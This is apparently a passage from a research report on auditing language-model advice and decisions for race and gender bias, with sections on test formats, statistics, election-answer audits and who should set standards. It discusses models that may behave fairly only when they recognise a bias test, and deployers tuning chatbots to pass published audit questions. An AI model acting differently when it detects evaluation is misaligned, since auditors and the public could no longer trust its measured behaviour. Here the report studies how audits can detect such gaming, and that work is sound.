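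The test used 600 requests for charitable help with medical bills, rent or education. Names signalled each requester's sex and whether they were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Fourteen models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several requests side by side, and divided $10,000 among them. In the transparent version, the requests in a set were identical except for the names. In the disguised version, the requesters' circumstances also differed, but each group had each set of circumstances equally often across the whole test.

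| Task | Average result by race |
|---|---|
| Rating one request | Black people scored 0.09 points higher than White people, Hispanic people 0.06 and Asian people 0.05 |
| Ranking requests side by side | Asian people came 0.067 positions lower than White people; Black people showed no clear difference |
| Dividing money, transparent | Nearly all models gave everyone an equal share, and the average gap was $36 |
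| Dividing money, disguised | The average gap was $121 |

An auditor could therefore have reported a bias in favor of minorities, a bias against them or almost none, depending on the format. These differences were all small. The reason for a person's hardship mattered much more. Models gave $469 more to people whose hardship had an outside cause than to people whose own choices had caused it.

The rating result is probably the most relevant to advice, because a salary chatbot usually answers one person at a time rather than ranking people against each other.

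### The same comparison in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the format would also reverse the result in three fields that regulators watch. They took 12 invented résumés, 12 credit files and 12 emergency cases, and put each of the 40 names Lukk had used on every one. Five models judged them: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Including follow-up experiments, the researchers sent 40,726 requests.

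Each model worked in three formats:

- **Rating:** it gave one application a priority from 1 to 5.
- **Yes or no:** it decided whether to shortlist the job applicant, approve the credit or escalate the patient to urgent care.
- **Ranking:** it put four applications in order, with ties allowed.

Before collecting any data, Vohra and Ravikiran decided that their main test would be whether the result for Black job applicants changed direction between rating and ranking. It did not. They had also planned 36 comparisons, covering four group contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against White applicants, and women against men) in three fields and three formats. None was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

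Models rated Black job applicants 0.047 points higher than White applicants (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092), about half of Lukk's 0.09. The difference in yes/no decisions was much nearer zero. Models shortlisted 56% of applicants overall, and the rate for Black applicants was 0.2 percentage points lower than for White applicants.

An applicant's place in the list mattered about as much as any demographic trait. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on rankings, but the estimates are too uncertain to show that list position mattered more. If an audit always put Daniel's application above Claire's, this advantage could easily look like a preference for men.

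The researchers also found a mistake in their own work. When they reworded the instructions for part of the hiring test, Black applicants seemed to score about a third of a standard deviation lower. But their schedule for assigning names had given Black applicants weaker résumés, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for White applicants. The effect disappeared when they compared the groups on the same résumés. Another team that followed the same schedule would have reproduced the false result.

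### What the audit could have missed

A finding of no bias means little unless the audit could have detected bias. Auditors can check this with a planted disparity, a bias of known size added to the test data. For example, they could subtract $1,000 from every salary figure a chatbot gave to women and check whether their analysis finds an extra gap of about $1,000.

Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of four sizes in the triage rankings:

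| Planted | Recovered | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted sizes, but the two smallest could be due to chance. An audit with this precision would reliably detect a disparity of 0.25 but could miss one of 0.10. The ranking penalty Lukk reported was smaller still, at 0.067 positions.

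To look for a penalty of 0.067 positions, the researchers collected another 12,000 ranked places in hiring. The combined data ruled out a penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 positions. This is good evidence, but slightly weaker than a planned test would give, because they decided to collect more data after seeing the first result. Lukk's penalty was also for a different group, Asian applicants. The smallest ranking effects the study could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so a penalty of 0.067 could exist in either field.

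Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's charity requests on their five models. The rating advantage for Black people and the ranking penalty for Asian people were in the same direction as before, but both confidence intervals included zero. None of the five was among Lukk's fourteen models, so this did not repeat the audit on the same systems. The two studies' results may differ because of the materials, the permission to give ties or the newer models.

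Vohra and Ravikiran warn that their study does not certify any of the five models as fair. They signalled identity only through names, used only 12 invented profiles in each field and switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models. They also tested bare models on decisions about applicants, so a salary chatbot built on one of those models, with its own system prompt and memory, could still give Claire a lower figure.

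### Tests that models recognise

A model might treat people equally only when a request looks like a bias test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected laboratory conditions and reduced pollution. A language model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, since bias tests and discussions of them may appear in its training data.

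Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. When the applications differed only in names signalling race, the models described 89% of the requests as fairness or bias tests when answering in their own words, and 100% when choosing from a list of purposes. The models had also ranked every one of these sets of applications as a tie.

The experiment can't show whether the models hid a preference because they recognised the test or gave ties because the applications were otherwise identical. They also gave ties every time the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and a tie may be the right answer when there is no relevant difference. Lukk had argued that equal shares were specific to comparisons of race and sex, because models did not give equal shares when the reasons for hardship differed. Those reasons are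 relevant to who should get help, so a hobby is a fairer comparison. However, the models also called 89% of the hobby comparisons bias tests, so recognising a test could explain those ties too.

Asking models to choose from a list of purposes was a poor way to measure whether they recognized the disguised fairness tests. With the list, models called 70% of the disguised sets fairness tests, but they also called 74% of the sets that compared no demographic groups fairness tests. Without the list, they called only 2% of the disguised sets fairness tests. Seeing "fairness" among the options apparently prompted many of the answers.

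The models never described single applications this way when they answered in their own words. That is encouraging for audits of advice, because an auditor can send Claire's question and Daniel's separately. The questions should also look ordinary. A request that ends with an instruction to reply with one number and no other text may be easier to recognise as a test than one worded like a real job applicant's.

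### Different signs of the same identity

Auditors often signal a demographic group with one type of cue and assume that another would give the same result. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and law. They built on the questions from Kearney and colleagues and tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

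The researchers signalled race in four ways. They added a name to the model's memory, added a direct statement such as "User is a Black male" to the memory, put a real person's earlier conversation before the question, or rewrote the question in African American Vernacular English. They used the first three methods to signal gender.

Different lists of names for the same group had almost identical effects on the answers, with a correlation of about 0.99. The effects of names and direct statements of identity were less strongly correlated (0.84), and those of dialect correlated poorly with those of the other cues (0.49). The same kind of cue had very similar effects for Black and White users, with a correlation of about 0.98. The type of cue therefore affected the pattern of answers more than the group it signalled.

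The direction of bias also changed with the cue. In eight of the study's nine combinations of model and subject, at least two cues for race gave clearly opposite results, and the same was true of gender. All three salary tests had such reversals. An auditor who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

These percentages measure disagreement with the majority rather than error, because the majority isn't necessarily right. Results from names rarely differed from the majority, but three of the seven sources of racial cues were lists of names, and their results agreed closely with one another. Results from dialect and earlier conversations differed more often, and these cues are closer to how real users may reveal their identity to a chatbot.

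This is partly because models often failed to infer the intended group. Llama and GPT-5.2 identified more than 99% of Black users from a direct statement, but fewer than 2% from an earlier conversation. The rate from names was 5% to 36%, depending on the model and the list of names.

The cues also changed other features of the text. Reading difficulty predicted the answers in all nine combinations. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, each extra school grade of difficulty was associated with a figure about $254 lower. A gap in the advice two writers get may therefore come from how complex their sentences are, but they would still get different advice.

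An audit is not repeatable if the standard only requires comparing women with men, because one team could signal gender through names and another through earlier conversations. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues, with a separate result for each. Averaging the results could hide gaps that run in opposite directions.

### Hiring audits that agree with themselves but not with others

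The hiring experiments that Wharton describes produced a result that held across several changes of format. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* used real applications for teaching jobs in a large public school district. The researchers changed the names and pronouns in each application and asked models to assess the candidate.

Across 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, women and candidates from racial minorities got slightly higher ratings than White men, often by a few percentage points, according to Wharton. The pattern persisted when the researchers described a predominantly White school district instead of a diverse one, reworded the instructions or removed the interview transcripts.

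The researchers also calculated impact ratios, but these were too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. An impact ratio compares different people, whose qualifications vary. Changing the name on one application removes that variation, so researchers can detect a smaller effect with the same number of applications.

Other teams have reached the opposite conclusion. Lukk lists several studies that also gave models one candidate at a time but found penalties for women or minorities. One explanation is the age of the models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 24,024 pairs of invented candidates on 6,006 real job postings, changing only the names within each pair. Vohra and Ravikiran cite it as finding that bias changed direction between older and newer models. Two audits from different years could therefore disagree even if both were right when published.

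### Random answers, updates and memory

A model may give different answers to the same request even when its operator has set it to give the same answer every time. Young and Matthews cite research in which the accuracy of models set this way varied by up to 15% between runs. They also cite a study in which AI agents in medicine changed their decisions in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated pairs, depending on the model, although the request was the same.

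Auditors need to measure how often answers change when the same question is repeated before they attribute a change to a name. Suppose a benefits checker gives a different answer to 12% of questions when the tester replaces Daniel's name with Claire's. If it also gives a different answer to 11% when the tester sends Daniel's version twice, the name accounts for at most about one percentage point. Where the software allows it, auditors can reduce this variation by using the same seed, the number that starts the random selection, for both names. OpenAI's interface did not offer this option for GPT-5.2 when Tonneau and colleagues tested it.

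Updates can also make an audit impossible to repeat, because the system it tested may no longer exist. Lukk used dated versions where possible, such as the GPT-4o release of 20 November 2024, but some developers offered only a name that they could reassign to a new model at any time. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model and test it again years later.

During the 2024 US presidential campaign, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost every day. They collected more than 16 million answers between July and November, Fortune (2025) reported. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) reports that the answers shifted over the period. Two teams asking identical questions, one in July and the other in October, could therefore have reached different findings.

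Memory makes two accounts on the same product behave like different systems. States United's *AI and Elections* describes tests of ChatGPT and Google's AI that used both a private browsing session and an account with a browsing history. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that researchers on a similar project said it was too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias and that they were still developing methods to analyse such data.

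An auditor can make the effect of a chatbot's memory repeatable by giving each new account a scripted history and publishing the script. The auditor should always use separate accounts to ask for Claire and for Daniel, because the chatbot might remember Claire's $118,000 and repeat it for Daniel, which would hide the gap.

### The developer interface and the public product

Large audits usually send questions through a developer interface (API), so they may bypass the instructions, search tools and filters added to the public product. This difference mattered in a dispute over voting information.

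The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features before the November 2026 midterm elections. The testers used the exact wording of popular searches that Google suggests. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about how to vote in an October sample were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

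The US broadcaster NPR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that the web version had given comparable results.

Both statements could be true, since safeguards can be missing from one channel and make little difference in the other. The public product may also have changed during October, so an answer from early in the month might not represent what voters saw at the end. On 14 October, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) set out new election safeguards. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported that these included directing Claude's users to official voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works.

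A fairly small experiment could settle the question. The testers would send the same questions through the developer interface and the website on the same days, and publish every answer with its date and channel. If a third of the developer interface's answers were wrong and 23% of the website's were, about 310 independent answers from each channel would give the testers an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

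Other tests of election answers produced quite different figures:

| Test | Headline result | What the testers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good | 13.9% | Answers about how to vote that were wrong or out of date |
| ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) | 29% | Answers that were incomplete, wrong or out of date |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) | Nearly 36% | Answers about elections with at least one factual error |

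Much of the difference between the first two comes from different definitions of a bad answer. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, classed 16% of answers as incomplete or unclear, 6% as out of date and 6% as inaccurate. Excluding the incomplete or unclear answers, its total is about 12%, close to the nonprofit's 13.9%. Forum AI's figure is harder to reconcile because it came out in May and covered four chatbots and different questions. Without a breakdown like ISD's, readers could easily mistake a difference in definitions for a contradiction.

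The nonprofit's test also found a gap between Spanish and English users that an English-only audit would have missed. The same voting questions led to a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time in Spanish and 14% of the time in English.

### A protocol in nine steps

Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that a defensible audit needs several formats, a planted disparity and a check that every group saw the same material. A fuller protocol for a salary chatbot could work as follows:

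1. **Freeze and name the version.** The auditor records the model version, system prompt, memory and search settings, channel and dates. If the deployer can't keep the product unchanged, the auditor sends a small set of identical questions every day and starts again if the answers shift.
2. **Register the plan.** Before collecting answers, the auditor lodges a dated plan with a public registry. It states the main comparison, the treatment of refusals and the correction for multiple comparisons, so that nobody can choose the most convenient result afterwards.
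3. **Draw questions from real use.** The auditor samples questions at random from the deployer's records, after removing personal details. An outside team without those records could use popular searches, as the voting testers did.
4. **Use several cues and formats.** Half the questions might ask for a figure and half for general advice, with gender signalled by name, direct statement or earlier conversation. Each question goes out for both sexes, and the auditor checks that this remains true in every subgroup.
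5. **Plant a disparity.** Someone outside the analysis team lowers the women's figures by $1,000 in some copies of the data and leaves other copies alone. The analysts have to identify which copies are which. If they can't, the audit is too weak to award a pass.
6. **Set the margins first.** The standard supplies the largest acceptable gap. The plan should also state how closely a second audit must agree with the first.
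7. **Publish the data.** The auditor releases the questions, answers, dates and code. Lukk published every model response, so other researchers can check the calculations even after a model disappears. Invented users make this possible without exposing anyone's private conversations.
8. **Hold back some questions.** The deployer does not see them before the test.
9. **Repeat after updates.** A new model or system prompt requires a full audit, and smaller changes require a short one. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, make the case for continuous checks on political answers, and the same reasoning applies to salaries.

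Changing the data in step 5 tests only the analysis, not whether the model picked up the cues or behaved differently because it detected a test. A more demanding check would use a private copy of the chatbot instructed to suggest $1,000 less to women. The auditor would run the whole audit on that copy without knowing whether it was the altered version or the original. This requires the deployer's help, so most outside researchers could not do it.

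The margin in step 6 has to allow for chance. If each team's estimate of the gap has a standard error of $150, two careful audits of the same unchanged chatbot will differ by up to about $415 in 95% of cases. Requiring agreement within $100 would reject many good audits. If the true gap is near the $1,000 limit, two teams may reach different verdicts by chance, which is another reason to allow an inconclusive result.

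### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot says yes to women and men at different rates. An approximate formula for the number of answers in each group is:

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here p is the overall share of yeses and d is the gap the auditor wants to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the audit would detect a real gap of size d four times out of five.

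With the 56% shortlisting rate from Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test and a gap of 5 percentage points, the result is:

n = 2 × 0.56 × 0.44 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,545

To detect a 5-point gap, the auditor would need about 1,545 independent answers for women and as many for men. Detecting a 2.5-point gap would take about 6,180 for each.

Answers to similar questions are not independent. If an auditor writes 20 versions of each question, a model that says yes to one version will probably say yes to many of the others. The auditor has to multiply the sample by a factor that depends on the number of versions (m) and the correlation between their answers (r):

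1 + (m − 1) × r

With 20 versions and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. The audit then needs about 4,480 answers for each group, or 224 questions with 20 versions each.

Adding rewordings helps less than adding questions. With only 12 original questions and the same correlation, even an unlimited number of rewordings would provide no more information than 120 independent answers. These calculations assume that women and men get different questions. If the auditor sends every question under both a woman's and a man's name, much of the shared variation cancels out and a smaller sample may be enough. The number of original questions still matters because the gap may vary from one question to another.

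Awarding a pass takes more data than detecting a gap. Suppose the limit is 5 points and the whole 95% confidence interval must fall within it. A completely unbiased chatbot would then need about 2,070 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of passing, or about 6,000 with the related prompts.

Auditing salary figures takes fewer answers. If the figures typically vary by $5,000 around their average, an audit needs about 525 independent answers per sex to give an unbiased chatbot an 80% chance of passing a $1,000 limit. For a $2,000 limit in a single occupation, it needs about 130 per sex. But if the standard covers 20 occupations, that chatbot has only about a 1% chance of passing in all of them. Doubling the sample to about 260 answers per sex in each occupation would raise the chance to roughly 80%.

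### Publishing a test without giving it away

Other teams can repeat an audit only if they know which questions it used, but a deployer that knows the questions can prepare for them. It could train the model on those questions or add an instruction to suggest the same salary to everyone who uses the test's wording. The chatbot would then pass the audit without giving Claire better advice. Developers can also train a model on the questions by accident, because published tests end up on the internet and models learn from text there.

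If a test is completely secret, the deployer can't check whether its questions are fair, and the public has to trust the auditor. Organisations that rank AI models also have to choose how many of their tests to keep secret. Linford (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Tops an AI Ranking With 60% Hidden Tests*, reports that one index has hidden 60% of its tests.

An auditor should make the method of a bias audit public but keep some of the questions secret until after the verdict. The auditor can publish the sampling rules, cues, formats, calculations and a large set of example questions. Before the test, the auditor can publish a digital fingerprint of the hidden questions, a short code that would change if anyone altered a word. When the auditor releases the questions after the verdict, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint.

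An auditor can also compare results on the public and hidden questions. If the gap is $200 on the public questions and $1,500 on the hidden ones, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, the deployer may have tuned the chatbot to the public test. The verdict should then rest on the hidden questions.

An auditor who tests a commercial product has to send the hidden questions to the company's servers, and the company could keep them. Each major audit therefore needs new questions, which may be easier or harder than the old ones. To check for this, the auditor can run both sets on an open model that never changes. If the measured bias differs between the sets on that model too, at least part of the change between audits comes from the questions.

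## Who should set the standard

Every body that might set a bias standard for AI advice lacks something the job requires. A legislature has authority over Claire's chatbot but rarely has the expertise to test it. The chatbot's developer has the expertise but no authority to decide what women should have to accept. Four questions help to compare the candidates:

- May the body make value choices that bind other people?
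- Does it know the subject of the advice, such as medicine or pay?
- Is it independent of the companies whose products face the test?
- Can it make those companies comply?

| Candidate | Value choices for others | Knowledge of the subject | Independence | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislatures and courts | Yes | Limited | Mostly, though companies lobby legislators | Yes |
| Sector regulators | Within limits set by law | Yes, in their own sector | Mostly | Yes, over the firms they supervise |
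| Standards organisations | No | Stronger on testing than on advice | Partial, because companies sit on the committees | Only if a law or contract relies on the standard |
| Developers | No | Stronger on the model than on the subject | No | Over their own products and, by contract, over deployers |
| Professional bodies | Only for their members | Yes, in their own field | Depends on who employs the members | Over members, if the licence is compulsory |
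| The affected public | Only through a vote or another fair procedure | Yes, about their own circumstances | Yes | No |

### Legislatures and courts

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends legislatures in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). He argues that when people disagree in good faith about justice, a vote among elected representatives respects each person's view equally. People can disagree in this way about whether Claire should get a higher figure to offset other people's discrimination.

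Car insurance shows why such choices need public authority. A 2004 European Union directive let governments allow insurers to charge men and women different prices if the statistics supported it. Young women often paid less because they had fewer serious accidents. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down this exemption, effective December 2012. The court held that an open-ended exemption contradicted the directive's aim of equal treatment. It did not find that the statistics were wrong, and more accident data could not have settled the question.

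The main objection to legislatures is that a majority can adopt rules that burden a minority or abandon rules that protect it. Colorado repealed its ban on algorithmic discrimination before it took effect. Courts can protect minorities, but only when somebody brings a case, and Claire is unlikely to sue over a difference she cannot see.

### When a government redefines bias

US federal rules on the government's own AI show how quickly an official definition can change. In March 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. For AI that affected people's rights, agencies had to consult affected communities and check whether accuracy or reliability differed significantly between demographic groups. If an agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had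 to stop using the system for decisions.

The next administration replaced this guidance in April 2025, keeping much of the system for overseeing AI but changing its focus. The new memo, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, still aims to "mitigate any unlawful discrimination". Goodman's (2025) *Accelerating AI in the US Government* observes that the words "equity" and "bias" disappeared from a companion memo on buying AI. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasises what survived, including chief AI officers and public lists of AI uses.

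President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), defines bias mainly as political slant. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) a dogma and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with DEI in AI.

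The order responded to real failures, such as a model that changed the race of the Founding Fathers in images, and a government can reasonably refuse to buy an inaccurate product. The order also counts discrimination by race or sex as part of DEI, so a chatbot that suggested lower salaries to women might breach it. But the order does not require anyone to test for this.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets out how agencies should apply the order. They must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use paired prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for the best case for a tax cut and then the best case against it. This resembles a counterfactual test, but it changes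 the politics of the question instead of the person asking, so a benefits chatbot could pass it and still give disabled people worse answers.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) passed the requirement on to the department's purchasing staff in May.

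The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, proposed new contract wording twice in 2026. Its March draft required "commercial efforts to ensure" compliance with the principles, and its June draft removed that qualification, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the June draft.

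The version of the GSA policy that took effect on 19 October mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. The government may test for bias and for "other factors determined by the Government", so a later administration could probably use this clause to test for gaps between women and men.

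The Pentagon kept the original language. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that a memo of 20 October requires compliance with the White House directives and supplies contract templates that Pentagon departments can adapt. Two federal buyers could therefore ask for different evidence about the same model.

Voters are entitled to elect a government that changes its policy on bias. But these changes came through memos, an executive order and a contract clause, none of which needed a vote in Congress. The changes also make results hard to compare over time, because a model's 2024 score for accuracy across groups and its 2026 score for political balance measure different things. A public body could reduce this problem by publishing the same set of measurements every year, regardless of which kind of bias concerns the current government.

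### Sector regulators

A health regulator is better placed than a legislature to judge how much harm a missed emergency does. It can also write a detailed bias standard, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has done for pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen.

*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) found that pulse oximeters missed low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. FDA guidance from 2013 had recommended testing the devices on at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. In January 2025, the agency proposed testing on at least 150 people with a wide range of skin tones. The proposal addressed much of what chatbot standards leave open, including whom to test and how many, but it came more than four years after the study.

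The greater difficulty for advice systems is that people's questions cross the boundaries between regulators. Someone who asks whether she can afford to stop work because of back pain needs advice on health, employment, benefits and money. Four regulators could set conflicting limits for one chatbot, or each could assume another was responsible. The Financial Conduct Authority already treats general-purpose chatbots as unregulated.

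A legislature could fix this by assigning each regulator a subject rather than a set of companies. The health regulator would then set the bias limits for medical advice, whether it came from a hospital's symptom checker or ChatGPT. Regulators would need new legal powers and more staff to oversee companies they do not now supervise.

### Standards organisations

Standards organisations bring together engineers and statisticians from many countries to agree on how to measure something. Without them, each regulator might invent its own test, and a deployer could face a dozen versions of the same question about Claire and Daniel.

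In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) object that the Act leaves value-laden choices to private standards bodies that are poorly suited to decide questions of fundamental rights. Large companies can afford to send staff to years of standards meetings, while few charities or patient groups can.

Even getting access to the standards can be difficult. Campaigners had to go to court to get free access to four European standards, mostly on toy safety. The Court of Justice ruled in their favour in 2024, partly because the standards formed part of EU law. If a bias standard had the same legal role, Claire might have had to pay to find out how large a gap the law allowed.

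Existing standards on AI bias mostly do not set a maximum acceptable gap. This frustrates auditors, but it is arguably the right choice for an unelected organisation. Such an organisation can still specify the sample size, the calculations and the contents of the report.

### Developers

Developers know their models best and can change them fastest. If a test showed that a model gave women lower salary figures than men, the developer might correct it within days, long before a regulator could finish a consultation. But a company has good reason to prefer a standard its own product will pass.

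The federal contract clause shows how companies try to shape the rules. In July 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked GSA to limit the duty on unbiased AI to commercially reasonable efforts. The final wording is close to this, though other comments may also have influenced it. The request was understandable, because a company that resells a model cannot guarantee how the model will behave. But a duty to make reasonable efforts covers only what the company does, so a company could meet it and still supply a biased chatbot.

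Staff at AI developers may want stricter rules than their employers do. For the doctoral study *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners who help design, develop or govern AI systems. They described their organisations' fairness programmes as fragmented and unevenly applied, and said they often had to justify fairness work against deadlines and budgets. Several wanted standardised oversight or global benchmarks, such as those in the EU AI Act. Nine interviews cannot show how common these views are, and people who agree to discuss AI bias may care about it more than their colleagues do. Still, the interviews suggest that an outside standard would help some employees justify fairness work they already want to do.

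### Disclosure and evaluation without a pass mark

Raman and colleagues would replace limits on general-purpose AI with mandatory disclosure and evaluation, and leave others to act on the results in particular settings.

Raman and colleagues give several reasons for this approach. A change that makes a model fairer in one setting can make it useless in another. For example, a model trained never to produce racist language might be unable to find the clauses in old property deeds that barred Black buyers. Researchers also know too little about how training choices affect finished products to write reliable rules for training. And publicity can change behaviour without a pass mark, as when audits led to the suspension of predictive policing systems.

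The proposal asks for more than one kind of evaluation. Tests can be run before or after release, on real or artificial data, and by people inside or outside the company, which gives eight combinations. For example, a benchmark is usually an internal test on artificial data before release, while an incident report comes from a real user after release. Raman and colleagues accept that market pressure alone would not produce enough disclosure.

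Their argument is strongest for uses that nobody can foresee and weaker for salary advice, which people already request in large numbers. Regulators know enough about salary advice to choose a limit, even if the model also writes poems and code. Disclosure could therefore be the general rule, with limits added for common questions where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

### Professional bodies

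*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) argues that AI engineers should need a licence to build commercial products, as doctors need one to treat patients. Engineers would have to show competence and follow technical and ethical standards written by their profession, and they could lose their livelihood if their work fell below a minimum standard of care.

The case for licensing engineers is that companies push them to work quickly, while governments lack expertise and lawsuits against technology companies rarely succeed. Developers built hundreds of AI tools for COVID-19 within months, some in four weeks, and reviews found that they had basic errors and that none was ready for use on patients. An engineer who could lose a licence would have a stronger reason to refuse such work. The practitioners Malone-Gawu interviewed might welcome that support.

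Licensing engineers would not cover every source of bias in advice, because some bias may come from a system prompt written by the marketing department. An engineer may also be able to measure a difference in the advice given to people aged 25 and 80 without knowing whether a fever is more urgent at 80. Sharma proposes separate standards for each field, which would help only if doctors, lawyers and other specialists took part in writing them.

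The kidney equation shows that professional bodies can supply medical judgement but cannot always make it binding. Twelve years after the equation appeared, two medical organisations recommended dropping its race multiplier, but hospitals did not have to follow the recommendation. The change became compulsory only when a body with public authority adopted it. The national transplant network, which operates under a federal contract, barred race-based calculations for transplant candidates in 2022 and required hospitals to begin correcting Black patients' waiting times in 2023.

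### The affected public

The people who receive biased advice have the strongest claim to be heard, but they do not all want the same rule. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) asked people to judge predictions about crime and skin cancer. The participants' choices best matched demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena and colleagues (2019) asked people how to divide a loan between two applicants. They tended to prefer a split in proportion to the applicants' repayment rates.

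These results are compatible because the tasks were different, but they show that a pollster could get support for either rule by choosing the question. Demographic parity would also be a poor rule for a symptom checker because, like the four-fifths rule, it ignores differences in need.

Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, asked people to choose which biases deserved investigation. The researchers took activities from the American Time Use Survey, which divides daily life into 17 domains, such as childcare, shopping and government services. GPT-5.4 wrote scenarios with two reasonable choices, and the researchers had it play 20 characters from each group. The groups differed by race, gender identity or political ideology. The gap in each scenario was:

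Gap = highest share of any group choosing an action − lowest share of any group choosing it

In one scenario, 25% of very conservative characters completed the census online, compared with 100% of every other political group, a gap of 75 percentage points. The researchers found 506 scenarios with statistically significant gaps. That count is not a measure of how common bias is, because they were looking for gaps and rewrote scenarios that did not produce one.

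They then showed pairs of cases, drawn from a balanced set of 306, to 500 American adults and asked which case in each pair should have priority for a bias review. The participants made 8,010 choices. Their priorities matched neither the largest gaps nor particular subjects:

| Possible guide to priority | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of the gap | Almost no correlation for race (0.04) or gender identity (0.06), and a weak one for political ideology (0.26) |
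| Domain of daily life | Explained 6.4% of the variation in priority; high-priority cases came from 16 of the 17 domains |
| Stakes | Cases with higher stakes got more priority |
| Unanimity | Cases in which every character in a group made the same choice got more priority |

The highest-ranked case concerned socialising before a job interview, and the lowest concerned reading to a child for longer at bedtime. The ranking is only an indirect test of whether people care most about the fields that regulators already cover, because the survey's domains are not legal categories. Still, it suggests that an audit limited to those fields would miss some cases the public wants examined.

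The participants were much less reliable as judges. When the researchers repeated pairs to measure agreement, people chose the same case only 52.9% of the time, barely better than chance. Some also dismissed a gap because it matched a stereotype they believed, or objected to one because it didn't. When male characters called caregivers more often than female characters did, one participant doubted the numbers because "Women are more attentive to children's needs for sure". In another scenario, every non-binary character made their own name tag, but that case ranked 276th out of 306.

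The sample was not representative of the country, and 45% of participants were liberal or very liberal, compared with 23% conservative or very conservative. The study also tested characters played by a model, not advice to real users. Even so, Alexander and colleagues sensibly conclude that public rankings should guide further investigation but should not alone decide whether a gap is harmful. They also recommend recording disagreement and deliberately including the groups the cases portray, since a majority can overlook a harm it doesn't experience.

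### Dividing the work

No candidate has all four qualities, so the work has to be divided. The argument for giving values to public bodies and methods to technical ones has four steps:

1. Deciding which differences in advice are acceptable is a value choice.
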